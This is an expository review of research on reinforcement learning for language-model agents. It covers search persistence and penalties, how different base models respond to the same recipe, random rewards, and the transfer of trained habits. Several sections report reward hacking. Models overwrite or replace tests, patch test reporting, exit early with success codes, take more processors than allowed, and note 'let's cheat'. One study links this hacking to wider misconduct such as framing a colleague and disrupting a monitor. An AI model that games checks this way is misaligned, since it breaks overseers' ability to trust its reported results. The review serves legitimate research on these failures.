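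A reward based on recall can favour a longer search when rewards based on precision or F1 would favour stopping early. Suppose a question has six relevant documents. An agent that stops after finding three and returns only those has a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. If it keeps searching and returns ten documents, five of them relevant, its recall rises to 83%, but its precision falls to 50% and its F1 to 0.63.

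Tsymboi and colleagues switched to recall, and the number of searches per run rose during RL in both English and Russian. They give no figures for the earlier experiments, so the size of the difference is unknown. The harness also enforces some persistence. The agent works in up to five rounds and must make at least five searches before starting a new round. Until the last round, the harness rejects a final list if the agent has marked at least half of the question as unresolved. T-Search would therefore be less persistent in software without these rules.

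### Penalties for needless searching

For agents that give an answer, the more common problem may be searching too much. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent with a reward for the final answer only. By step 50, the agent searched on almost every question, including those it could have answered from memory. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence, as one would expect when the reward doesn't penalize extra searches.

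A fixed penalty for each search made the agent search less but also lowered accuracy, and training collapsed at around step 250. Such a penalty can make guessing earn more reward than searching. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, each search subtracts 0.1, and the agent answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time by guessing and 25% of the time after two searches. The average reward is then 0.10 for guessing and 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 for searching.

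SAAS adjusts its penalty on searches to what the agent can do at that point in training. The agent attempts each question several times with search and several times without. If at least two attempts without search succeed, SAAS penalizes every search on that question. If only attempts with search succeed, it penalizes only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. If the attempts don't settle which case applies, it applies no penalty.

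Only fully correct answers can incur the penalty, so a wrong guess gains nothing by avoiding searches. For the hypothetical hard question above, if two searches were the fewest that worked, searching would earn 0.25 and guessing 0.10.

Tang and colleagues introduced the penalty only after accuracy had stopped improving. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, searches per question fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0, with only a small, temporary loss of accuracy. Using the penalty from the start lowered final accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. Deciding once, before training, which questions needed a search lowered it to 42.8%. That decision goes out of date because the agent changes during training. In an earlier run, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

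### Longer and shorter runs in MiroThinker

MiroMind, a company that builds research agents on Qwen models, makes the strongest claim that longer runs are better. *MiroThinker* (MiroMind Team, 2025) describes agents that can make up to 600 tool calls per task. To fit that many calls, the harness keeps only the five most recent tool results in the model's input.

After RL, MiroMind's 30B agent worked for much longer than the SFT-only version, and it scored 8 to 10 points higher on average across four benchmarks. The reward depended on the correctness and format of the answer, with no bonus for long runs. MiroMind calls the link between longer runs and higher scores "interactive scaling" and compares it to the benefit of a larger model.

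A stage of preference tuning came between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. It also doesn't show that the extra calls caused the gain. Training may have made the agent work longer and also improved its queries and its reading of the results. Limiting the final agent to the number of calls the SFT version typically made would help separate these explanations. MiroMind acknowledges that some of the additional calls were redundant.

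MiroMind's next report, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026), complicates the claim. It compares MiroThinker-1.7-mini with the earlier MiroThinker-1.5 on five benchmarks. The newer agent performed 16.7% better on average and used about 43% fewer rounds. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it performed 17.4% better with 61.6% fewer rounds. MiroMind does not specify whether the performance gains are relative or in percentage points.

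The two versions may not share a base model. Both have 30 billion parameters, but the report describes the 1.7 models only as built on Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, without naming the checkpoint, and gives no starting point for 1.5. Even if the base is the same, the versions differ in more than RL. MiroMind added a mid-training stage on planning, reasoning and summarising, and attributes the shorter runs to that stage. A stronger model also guided the preference tuning of 1.7-mini.

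The comparison is still evidence against a general rule that working longer is better, and MiroMind now argues that the quality of each step matters more than the number of steps. This is compatible with its earlier result, because an agent can benefit more from extra searches when its searches often fail.

Very long runs can also be a sign of failure. On 295 hard questions from BrowseComp, MiroThinker-1.7 averaged 1,185 steps, equivalent to almost four full attempts of 300 turns each. The harness restarts whenever an attempt ends without a valid answer, so unsuccessful runs add many steps to the average. When MiroMind added checks on intermediate steps, the average fell to 211 and accuracy rose from 32.1% to 58.5%. MiroMind had chosen questions that MiroThinker-1.7 often failed, so a second test might have shown some improvement even without the checks.

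### Measuring whether an agent stopped at the right time

A better measure of persistence would account for what the agent already knew when it continued. Tang and colleagues use two such measures. The first is how often the agent searched on questions it could have answered from memory, as a share of those questions, and the second is the share of all searches that came after the agent had enough evidence. The table gives averages over seven sets of questions for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

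| Agent | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched when memory was enough | Searches after enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% | 18.9% |
| StepSearch | 47.6% | 1.69 | 99.9% | 24.3% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100% | 19.5% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% | 6.3% |

HiPRAG, which rewards individual search steps, made 75% more searches than Search-R1, but the share made after it already had enough evidence was nearly the same. Much of the extra searching may have been useful, since HiPRAG was also 7 points more accurate. SAAS wasted far fewer searches and was almost as accurate as HiPRAG overall, although it scored 8 points lower on Natural Questions, one of the seven datasets.

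Both measures detect only excessive searching, so an agent that never searched would score a perfect 0% on each, however many questions it got wrong. A fuller test would also count the runs in which the agent stopped with evidence missing and searches still available, separately from runs that the harness ended at the limit. Benchmarks that list the documents needed for each question, such as those of Tsymboi and colleagues, make this possible.

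The test should also use more than one limit on calls, because the ranking of the two *ASTER* models depended on that limit.

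## The same training applied to different base models

Most of the experiments so far kept the model fixed and changed its training, but researchers have also applied one recipe to several models. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the same training made one model reason at greater length and another repeat itself until it hit the token limit. The same small number of bad examples led to near-constant reward hacking in some models and almost none in another. Even random rewards raised one model's score by over 20 points, while doing little or nothing for others.

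Some of these experiments started from instruction-tuned models, so the differences between models can come from their developers' post-training as well as from pretraining.

### Ten base models and nearly the same recipe

In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), Zeng, Huang and colleagues trained ten base models with GRPO, each on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, with no reward for format. The algorithm's settings were the same for every model.

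The recipe varied slightly between models, in the prompts and in the difficulty of the problems. Detailed prompts made training unstable for models that follow instructions poorly, so four of the ten got simpler prompts. Training also failed when the problems were too hard for the model, so the group sorted the problems into three levels of difficulty and matched the level to the model.

Average accuracy on six tests rose for all ten models, and responses grew longer for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The group then used GPT-4o to label habits in the responses, such as verification (checking a result) and backtracking (dropping one approach and trying another). The table shows seven of the models.

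| Base model | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Change in self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% | 18.6% | stayed rare |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | verification rose three- to fourfold |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% | 29.2% | verification rose three- to fourfold |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5% | 36.1% | some growth, but mostly more division into subgoals |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% | 49.6% | from almost none to about half of responses |
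| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | common from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | common from the start, little change |

RL training made Mistral-Small-24B check its work more often. Qwen2.5-7B already had this habit, so the same training gave it longer responses and higher scores but hardly changed how often it checked itself. A researcher who trained only Mistral could therefore conclude that RL teaches a model to check its work.

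Response length was a particularly poor guide for Mistral-7B. Many of its responses ran to the token limit, and Zeng and colleagues found these to be gibberish in a mixture of languages. Its average accuracy still more than tripled, and about two-thirds of the gain came from GSM8K, the easiest of the six tests.

The effect of a grader's rules also varied with the model. When the grader required answers in a fixed format, the models explored fewer approaches and became less accurate, especially if they had followed instructions poorly before training. A format rule that looks harmless on Qwen2.5 could therefore seriously hurt another model's performance.

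### Repetition in Llama and the effect of mid-training

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, with the same GRPO settings, problems, prompt and 4,096-token response limit. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer, and its scores rose on every test. Llama's responses quickly grew to the limit, but its scores barely improved, and fell on GSM8K. It typically gave a final answer straight away and then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

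Any bias from the length term in the loss applied to both models, so it can't explain the difference by itself. But the problems may have contributed, since they came from the hard set that Zeng and colleagues had prepared for Qwen. Llama-3.2-3B might have done better on easier ones. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the larger Llama-3.1-8B learned from a simpler prompt, and its longer responses contained more verification.

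To find out what Llama lacked, Wang and colleagues gave it another 20 billion tokens of mid-training before RL, with a different mixture of data each time:

| Data added in mid-training | Result after RL |
|---|---|
| none | little gain, repetition up to the limit |
| FineMath-4plus, a set of mathematical web pages | little gain, repetition up to the limit |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro, a cleaner set of mathematical web pages | large gain |
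| MegaMath-Web-Pro and short worked answers | no further gain |
| the same, plus examples of following instructions | further gain after 200 steps, smoother growth in length |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro and long worked answers | larger gain, but sudden drops in accuracy and jumps in length |
| the same, plus examples of following instructions | further gain after 150 steps, but still unstable |

The quality of the web pages made a large difference even though both sets were about mathematics. Long worked answers improved accuracy but made responses grow uncontrollably long again. To control the length, the group had to change the RL recipe, using a different prompt and a token limit that rose during training. The base model therefore also affected how carefully the recipe had to be tuned.

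After mid-training on 200 billion tokens and then on 20 billion more of worked examples, Llama matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size after RL, so its architecture was evidently not the obstacle. Longer mid-training often improved the results of RL without much changing the model's test scores before RL, so a developer who chose a base model by those scores could easily miss the difference.

### Countdown-Code and a few bad examples

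*Countdown-Code* (2026), by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, gives the clearest comparison of hacking across models. The task is a number puzzle presented as a small coding job. One file contains the numbers, the target and an empty line for the solution, and another contains the test. The model can rewrite both files. It earns the reward if the test passes, but a hidden check compares its solution with the original puzzle. A reply counts as a hack if it passes the test but fails the hidden check, so the hack rate doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

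The group first ran RL on eight models without any preparation. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

It then prepared those six with SFT on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. When o4-mini was stuck, it had sometimes rewritten the test, and the group kept every solution that passed, as many developers do. Hacks made up 1.2% of the 15,599 examples, or about 190. Right after SFT, the models still hardly ever hacked. The same RL as before then gave very different results:

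| Model | Hack rate, RL only | Hack rate, SFT with 1.2% hacks, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | near zero | 80–90% at its peak in training, 96% in a final test |
| Qwen3-8B | near zero | 80–90% at its peak in training |
| Qwen3-4B | near zero | under 20% |
| Llama3.2-3B | near zero | under 20% |
| Llama3.1-8B | near zero | near zero |

The group also repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the bad examples. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles properly. The roughly 190 bad examples therefore raised this model's hacking rate by over 90 percentage points, while they had almost no effect on Llama3.1-8B.

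Llama models can also learn to hack. Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80% with each set. Qwen2.5-3B reached only 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and about 50% with the other two sets. The group did not run this test on Llama3.1-8B, which might also start hacking if a larger share of its training examples were hacks.

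The set with 5% hacks had 100 hacks, compared with 190 in the original set, yet Llama3.2-3B hacked far more after training on the smaller set. The group concludes that the proportion of bad examples matters more than their number. But this set also had far fewer honest examples (1,900 compared with about 15,400), so the model may have been worse at the puzzle and had more to gain from hacking.

With RL alone, Qwen2.5-3B hacked in about 60% of replies, more than after SFT on any of the three contaminated sets, so the honest examples in those sets may have reduced its hacking. SFT on mostly honest data may reduce hacking in a model that would find the hack anyway, but introduce it in a model that wouldn't.

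### Two different pictures of Qwen

The group also tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, showing them up to three of the tests for each problem. Another model flagged solutions that simply returned the expected values. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, it flagged 38% from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 41% from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 17% from Qwen3-8B. Before this training, the rates for the two Qwen2.5 models were 3% and 4%. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training was about twice that for Qwen3-8B, although the two had hacked at similar rates in the puzzles.

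*Countdown-Code* makes Qwen look prone to hacking, but the non-profit research group EleutherAI came to nearly the opposite view of Qwen3. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in their graders. EleutherAI tried many variations of RL on Qwen3 8B and 14B, and the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for flaws. Llama models were noticeably worse at finding the flaws, even when asked.

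EleutherAI then used SFT to train Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, and tested them on the other 13. The two models were about equally able to find the exploits, succeeding in about 35% of cases when prompted to look for them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, compared with under 5% for Qwen3.

The two studies conflict less than they seem. With RL alone, Qwen3-8B did not learn to hack in *Countdown-Code* either. After SFT alone, it hacked in 3% of its passing solutions on HumanEval, which is close to EleutherAI's figure for Qwen3 32B. The high rates appeared only when RL followed SFT on bad examples. EleutherAI does not report running RL on Qwen3 after fine-tuning it on exploits, so it may not have tested the combination that produces high rates of hacking.

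The number of different hacks probably mattered too. In *Countdown-Code*, replacing the test works on every puzzle, and the SFT data included examples of this hack. EleutherAI's set has an average of about 29 problems for each kind of flaw, and an exploit for one kind usually fails on another, so RL has far fewer successful hacks to reinforce. *Steering RL Training*, described earlier, supports this explanation, since Qwen3-4B learned to hack within about 100 steps when a single trick worked on every problem. Qwen3 therefore seems to learn a hack quickly when it always works, but to be slow to extend hacking from one kind of flaw to another.

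### Random rewards on Qwen, Llama and OLMo

The base model can also determine whether the grader needs to be right at all. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several kinds of reward. On MATH-500, where the model had scored 49.4%, the gains were:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| the model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
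| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| nothing, since a coin toss decided | 21.4 points |
| any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

The same random rewards barely improved Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models or made them worse. OLMo 2 clearly improved only when correct answers were rewarded. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed when the rewards were flipped, as described earlier, for 30% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B could be trained with a larger share flipped without collapsing.

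Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an unusual tendency to write Python code and make up the output, since it had no way to run the code, and that this could explain part of its gain. It did this in 65% of its answers before training, and those answers were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. After training with random rewards, almost 96% of answers contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59%, which would account for roughly half of the gain.

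Reasoning in code helps only some models. When each model had to begin its answer with a promise to use Python, without any additional training, accuracy rose by 15 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but fell by 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 22 points for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Training that makes a model write more code could therefore help or harm it, depending on how well it already reasons in code.

### Clipping, contamination and model strength

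Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, GRPO's cap on how far each update can move a probability, usually 20% in either direction. Within that range, random increases and decreases cancel out on average. If the probability drifts outside the range, only updates that push it back still count.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how clipping favours likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, so clipping can push its probability up or down. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the top of the band is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. Over many updates, whatever the model already tends to write should become more common.

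When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the gains disappeared in their main runs, though with other random seeds accuracy rose or fell by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same model and similar settings in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, but accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Results vary so much that a handful of runs can't show whether clipping causes the gains. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still attribute the gains to clipping.

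A second explanation is contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data probably included many MATH-500 problems, as its answers to incomplete questions suggested earlier. Wu and colleagues found that the model could reproduce the last 40% of a problem word for word in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama3.1-8B. They generated random arithmetic problems to test RL on questions the model could not have seen. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily on these problems, but random rewards gave only small, unstable gains, which faded on longer problems.

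Shao and colleagues' own results also fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10 points and correct ones by 15. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), by Yan, Li and colleagues, looked for memorised answers inside the models. During training with wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 while getting worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo 2 got worse at both. The researchers could also raise or lower Qwen's score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons. However, they counted a question as leaked whenever the model's answer went from wrong to right during training, and some answers may have changed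 for other reasons, such as better formatting.

Format probably accounts for part of the gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much better on MATH-500 without its official chat template. Much of the apparent learning only raised the model's score with the template to the level it already reached without it. Chandak and colleagues criticised this kind of underestimated starting score.

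Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that stronger models benefit more. They used random rewards without clipping to train a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. With clipping, it improved by a similar amount. This shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out contamination, since the group says that both the original Llama and R1 show signs of contamination on this test. Some of the gain could also come from more answers finishing within the 8,192-token limit, which is tight for such a model.

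Their theory is less convincing than their experiment. It measures the expected harm from random rewards as

n(G − n) / G

where n is the number of correct answers in a group of G. With 16 answers, the harm is 1.75 if 14 are correct and 4 if eight are. But it is also 1.75 if only two are correct, so by this measure a very weak model is as safe as a strong one. The formula also predicts nearly the greatest possible harm for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at about 50% and gained 21 points.

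### Two OLMo 2 checkpoints with identical attempts

In all these comparisons, each model learned from its own attempts, so a stronger model also had better material to learn from. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), by Mao, Yu and colleagues, removed this difference by training two checkpoints of the 7B version of OLMo 2 on the same attempts. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each generated a set of attempts at synthetic arithmetic problems. The group assigned random rewards to these attempts, then trained each checkpoint on each set 16 times.

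| Attempts came from | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end of pretraining | end of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| end of pretraining | early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| early mid-training | end of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| early mid-training | early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

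When both checkpoints were trained on the same attempts and rewards, the later one gained more on average. Using the later checkpoint's attempts added 2.3 points to the earlier checkpoint's gain and 9.2 points to its own, an interaction of 6.9 points between the model and its training data. The quality of a model's attempts therefore can't fully explain how it responds to random rewards. Contamination is also an unlikely explanation, because the problems were synthetic.

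Results varied widely between runs and between checkpoints. In a related experiment, where the same mid-training checkpoint generated new attempts as it learned, the average gain was 26.8 points, but only four of the eight runs reached high scores. Across 12 checkpoints from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. The checkpoint in the table had the largest gain of the 12, so it is a favourable example. Most of the mid-training checkpoints showed no large gain, although Mao and colleagues describe mid-training as the stage when a model becomes able to improve without correct feedback.

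The results with correct rewards are more robust. A checkpoint from early in pretraining gained 0.4 points on average, and the one from the end gained 79.5. Two other checkpoints both had 3.5% accuracy before RL, but their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. As in *OctoThinker*, a model's score before RL did little to predict how much RL could improve it.

The group also trained a later checkpoint on prompts of random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, some runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from random tokens, so the training probably made it more likely to use methods it already knew.

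### Where the base matters most

The choice of base model seems to matter most when the grader is poor. Training with random rewards either did not change or lowered the MATH-500 scores of Llama and OLMo 2, but it gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Clipping, memorised answers and answer format may all have contributed to Qwen's gain, but the effect of each depends on what the model was already likely to write. A grader that improves Qwen may therefore fail to improve another model, so a gain on Qwen is weak evidence that the grader is good.

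When RL makes a model more verbose, the base model strongly affects what the extra text contains. The same RL produced more verification in one model, more of the same reasoning in another and repetition in a third. Mid-training changed the content of the extra text even when the RL stayed the same. The loss, penalties and token limits in the recipe still greatly affect length.

The effects of the base model and the recipe on hacking are hard to separate. All the models in *Countdown-Code* had the same loophole, but most exploited it only after SFT on examples of it, and some hardly did even then. Model family doesn't predict hacking well, because the two Llama models behaved differently from each other and Qwen3 behaved differently across environments. Most of these results also come from one or a few training runs per model, and whether a model finds a hack can depend on chance.

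None of these experiments measured persistence, and their tasks mostly required a single reply. The studies of search and web agents varied the limits, rewards or examples far more systematically than the base model. It is therefore unknown whether the same RL would make agents built on Qwen and Llama keep searching for the same length of time.

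## Whether trained habits carry over to other tasks

An agent that learns to hack one set of tests may have learned to look for flaws anywhere, or only to use a few tricks on similar tasks. Studies from 2026 suggest that hacking carries over to other coding tasks in GPT-OSS models and Kimi K2.5. Some working habits also carry over from one kind of command-line work to another in an agent built on Qwen3-8B. Hacking led to wider misconduct in some Olmo 3 runs, but to hardly any in GPT-OSS-120B or Kimi K2.5.

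A habit is what an agent tends to do when it has a choice, while a skill is something it can do, such as writing a good search query. Success rates mostly measure skills, so a higher score on an unfamiliar task doesn't show that an agent's habits have changed.

### Skills in unfamiliar environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in one text environment at a time and tested them in five: an online shop (WebShop), a search engine (SearchQA), a household (ALFWorld), a grid world (BabyAI) and a crafting game (TextCraft). The 3B and 7B models gained an average of 51 and 41 points, respectively, in the environment where they had trained, and 3.3 and 3.4 points in the other four.

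Individual results differ widely from the averages. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both environments depend on searching. The untrained model often pasted the shopper's whole request into the search box, while the trained one picked out the key details. Training on BabyAI lowered the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent came to rely on the list. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so reliance on the list can't be the whole explanation.

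A similar experiment on a Llama model found mostly losses. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), RL began from two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one trained with 20 steps of RL on WebShop and the other with SFT on WebShop, ALFWorld and a simulated laboratory. The table shows success rates before and after RL in a different environment. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

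| RL environment | Test environment | Starting from brief RL | Starting from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 25.8% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |

SFT protected skills in the environments it covered, but the model lost more of its ability at Sokoban, which was not in the SFT data. The RL environment also affected how well skills carried over. When Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to what the agent saw during RL on WebShop, the SFT version scored 25.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% without the added text.

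The two studies' results conflict even where they use the same pair of environments. RL on WebShop raised Qwen2.5-3B's ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 23.1, slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's, and more than halved the Llama model's. The studies also differ in starting checkpoints and settings, so the base model may not explain the conflict.

These experiments provide less evidence about whether habits carry over. After RL on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model needed 4.2 turns per task instead of 10.8 and wrote 161 tokens instead of 625, but it was still working in BabyAI, so these results don't show whether it would be as brief in other environments. Xi and colleagues also describe an ALFWorld-trained agent that repeatedly sent almost the same query to the search engine. One such case can't show that ALFWorld training taught it to persist with a failing approach.

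### Working habits on the command line

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* that SFT gives an agent most of its individual skills, such as using particular commands, while RL mainly changes how it combines them over many turns. To test how far such changes spread, they sorted about 3,500 command-line tasks into eight domains and ran RL on an SFT version of Qwen3-8B, using either all eight domains or a subset.

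The narrowest run used about 800 tasks, all in debugging and systems work. The table combines the published results by domain, using task counts inferred from the percentages.

| Training | Debugging and systems (130 test tasks) | Other six domains (232 test tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| SFT, then RL on debugging and systems | 48.5% | 49.6% |
| SFT, then RL on all eight domains | 53.1% | 54.3% |

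RL on two domains helped about as much in the six untrained domains as in the two trained ones. Training on all eight added about 5 points in both groups, but this gain could come as easily from the larger number of tasks as from their variety. Training on four or six domains worked about as well as training on eight.

Yao and colleagues also used fixed rules to detect 12 behaviours in the agent's transcripts. One rule checks whether the agent inspected its work in the last three commands before finishing. Others measure how many commands nearly repeat earlier ones, or check whether a run ended in an error without the agent declaring the task complete. They compared six of the behaviours before and after RL on the two domains, and found changes in the untrained domains as well as the trained ones.

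This is evidence only that working habits transfer between similar tasks, since all eight domains came from the same collection of synthetic tasks and the agent used the same harness and command line throughout.

A habit can also become more common without improving results. Checking work before finishing was one of the two behaviours that best predicted success, so the group tried rewarding it. The agent checked its work more often but solved no more tasks. A small penalty for nearly identical commands, however, reduced repetition and improved the average score.

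### Broader SFT and early stopping

In an earlier experiment, Yao and colleagues found that the SFT data affected whether RL taught the agent to stop too soon. They used another set of command-line tasks, with a reward that gave partial credit:

reward = 0.5 × share of tests passed + 0.5 if every test passed

After SFT on a narrow set of examples, RL raised the agent's scores on tasks like those in training but lowered them on outside benchmarks. Its outputs also became shorter, and in the transcripts it passed some of the tests and then claimed to be done. An agent that passes six of ten tests and then declares the task finished earns 0.3 under the reward function used in RL. After SFT on a broader set, RL with the same reward function raised the benchmark scores.

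The group concludes that broad SFT reduces reward hacking, because an agent that can solve the tasks has less reason to take a shortcut. That is plausible, but the broad set was also nearly six times as large (78,000 examples compared with 13,600), and this experiment did not separate the effect of size from that of breadth. The evidence of hacking is also indirect, since it comes from scores, output length and a reading of transcripts rather than a hack rate.

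### Hacking on unfamiliar tasks

*Countdown-Code* showed that a habit of hacking number puzzles could carry over to short Python problems. A later study, from 2026, used RL alone to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of coding tasks with exploitable graders. Without being told about the flaws, the models learned to overwrite tests, read the expected answers and calculate results before a timer started. GPT-OSS also replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first, while Kimi never announced that it would cheat.

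Both models then tried to hack more often, and succeeded more often, in several environments they had not trained on. In one of these, an agent could speed up a calculation by taking more processors than it was allowed. The trained model also did the long calculations in advance and reused the results, an exploit the researchers had not expected.

The transfer was uneven, however. In a maze task, the agent found the file containing the reward function and exploited it on the few occasions when it looked, but it usually tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped. The models had evidently learned tricks and some readiness to use them, but had not learned to keep searching for new ones. A slight length penalty during training may have contributed.

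Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether the flaws in the graders cause this transfer or whether any RL on coding would cause it. They used two versions of GPT-OSS-20B that they had first trained to follow written rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations. One version learned that the rules applied simply because they had been assigned, and the other learned that the rules served American interests.

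Each version then received 50 steps of RL on either hackable or protected tasks. The hackable tasks came from the RL-only study. The protected tasks were software repairs in which the harness restored the original tests before grading, so editing them did not affect the grade. Afterwards, the models attempted programming problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task. No correct solution can pass these tests, so every pass is a hack. The prompt includes an instruction to stop and report the contradiction.

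| Version of GPT-OSS-20B | Hack rate after protected tasks | Hack rate after hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% |
| Rules based on American interests | 6.4% | 13% |

For the first version, the gap is between one hack and about 106 in 204 problems. The second version's gap is much smaller, and it is less certain because Khursheed and colleagues ran the protected training only once per version. On ImpossibleBench's software repair tasks, both versions hacked less after protected training than before any RL. The two sets of training tasks differed in more than their graders, but the results make it unlikely that coding RL alone explains the hacking.

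The evidence is weaker for tasks outside programming. School of Reward Hacks is a set of mostly written tasks whose prompts describe an exploitable grading method, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting grateful phrases. On these tasks, the assigned-rules version's hack rate rose from 23% to 30% even after training on protected tasks. A rise on such tasks after RL therefore doesn't prove that hacking has spread from flawed coding environments.

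### From hacking to wider misconduct

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude models which learned to hack coding tasks during RL also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. Because Claude's weights and training environments are private, a reproduction in March 2026 used the open models Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) and GPT-OSS (20B and 120B).

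The researchers built programming tasks with three flaws. A model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit the program with a success code before the tests finished, or add a file that changes how the test software reports results. Each of these could work on any problem.

Some models learned about the hacks from a prompt that described them and told the model not to use them. The others trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the hacks, such as invented news articles and blog posts, then had a short round of SFT and received no hints during RL.

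With the prompt, all four models learned to hack under most settings. With the documents, the two Olmo models did, but not the two GPT-OSS models. The researchers then ran Anthropic's six tests of misconduct, using a stricter judge because the original judges sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misaligned. The table lists the highest-scoring runs with the prompt and every run that learned to hack from the documents.

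| Model | Source of the hacks | Average of six tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, KL penalty 0 | prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 7B, KL penalty 0.02 | prompt | 4.3% | 18% | 2% |
| Olmo 32B, KL penalty 0 | prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, KL penalty 0 | prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, two runs | documents | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% | 4%, 10% |
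| Olmo 32B, two runs | documents | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% | 9%, 15% |

A high average could come mostly from one test rather than from misbehaviour across all six. In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, the colleague test accounted for 84% of the total, and the other five tests averaged 2.4%. For comparison, SFT on insecure code, an established way of producing wider misconduct, raised Olmo 32B's average by about 4 points.

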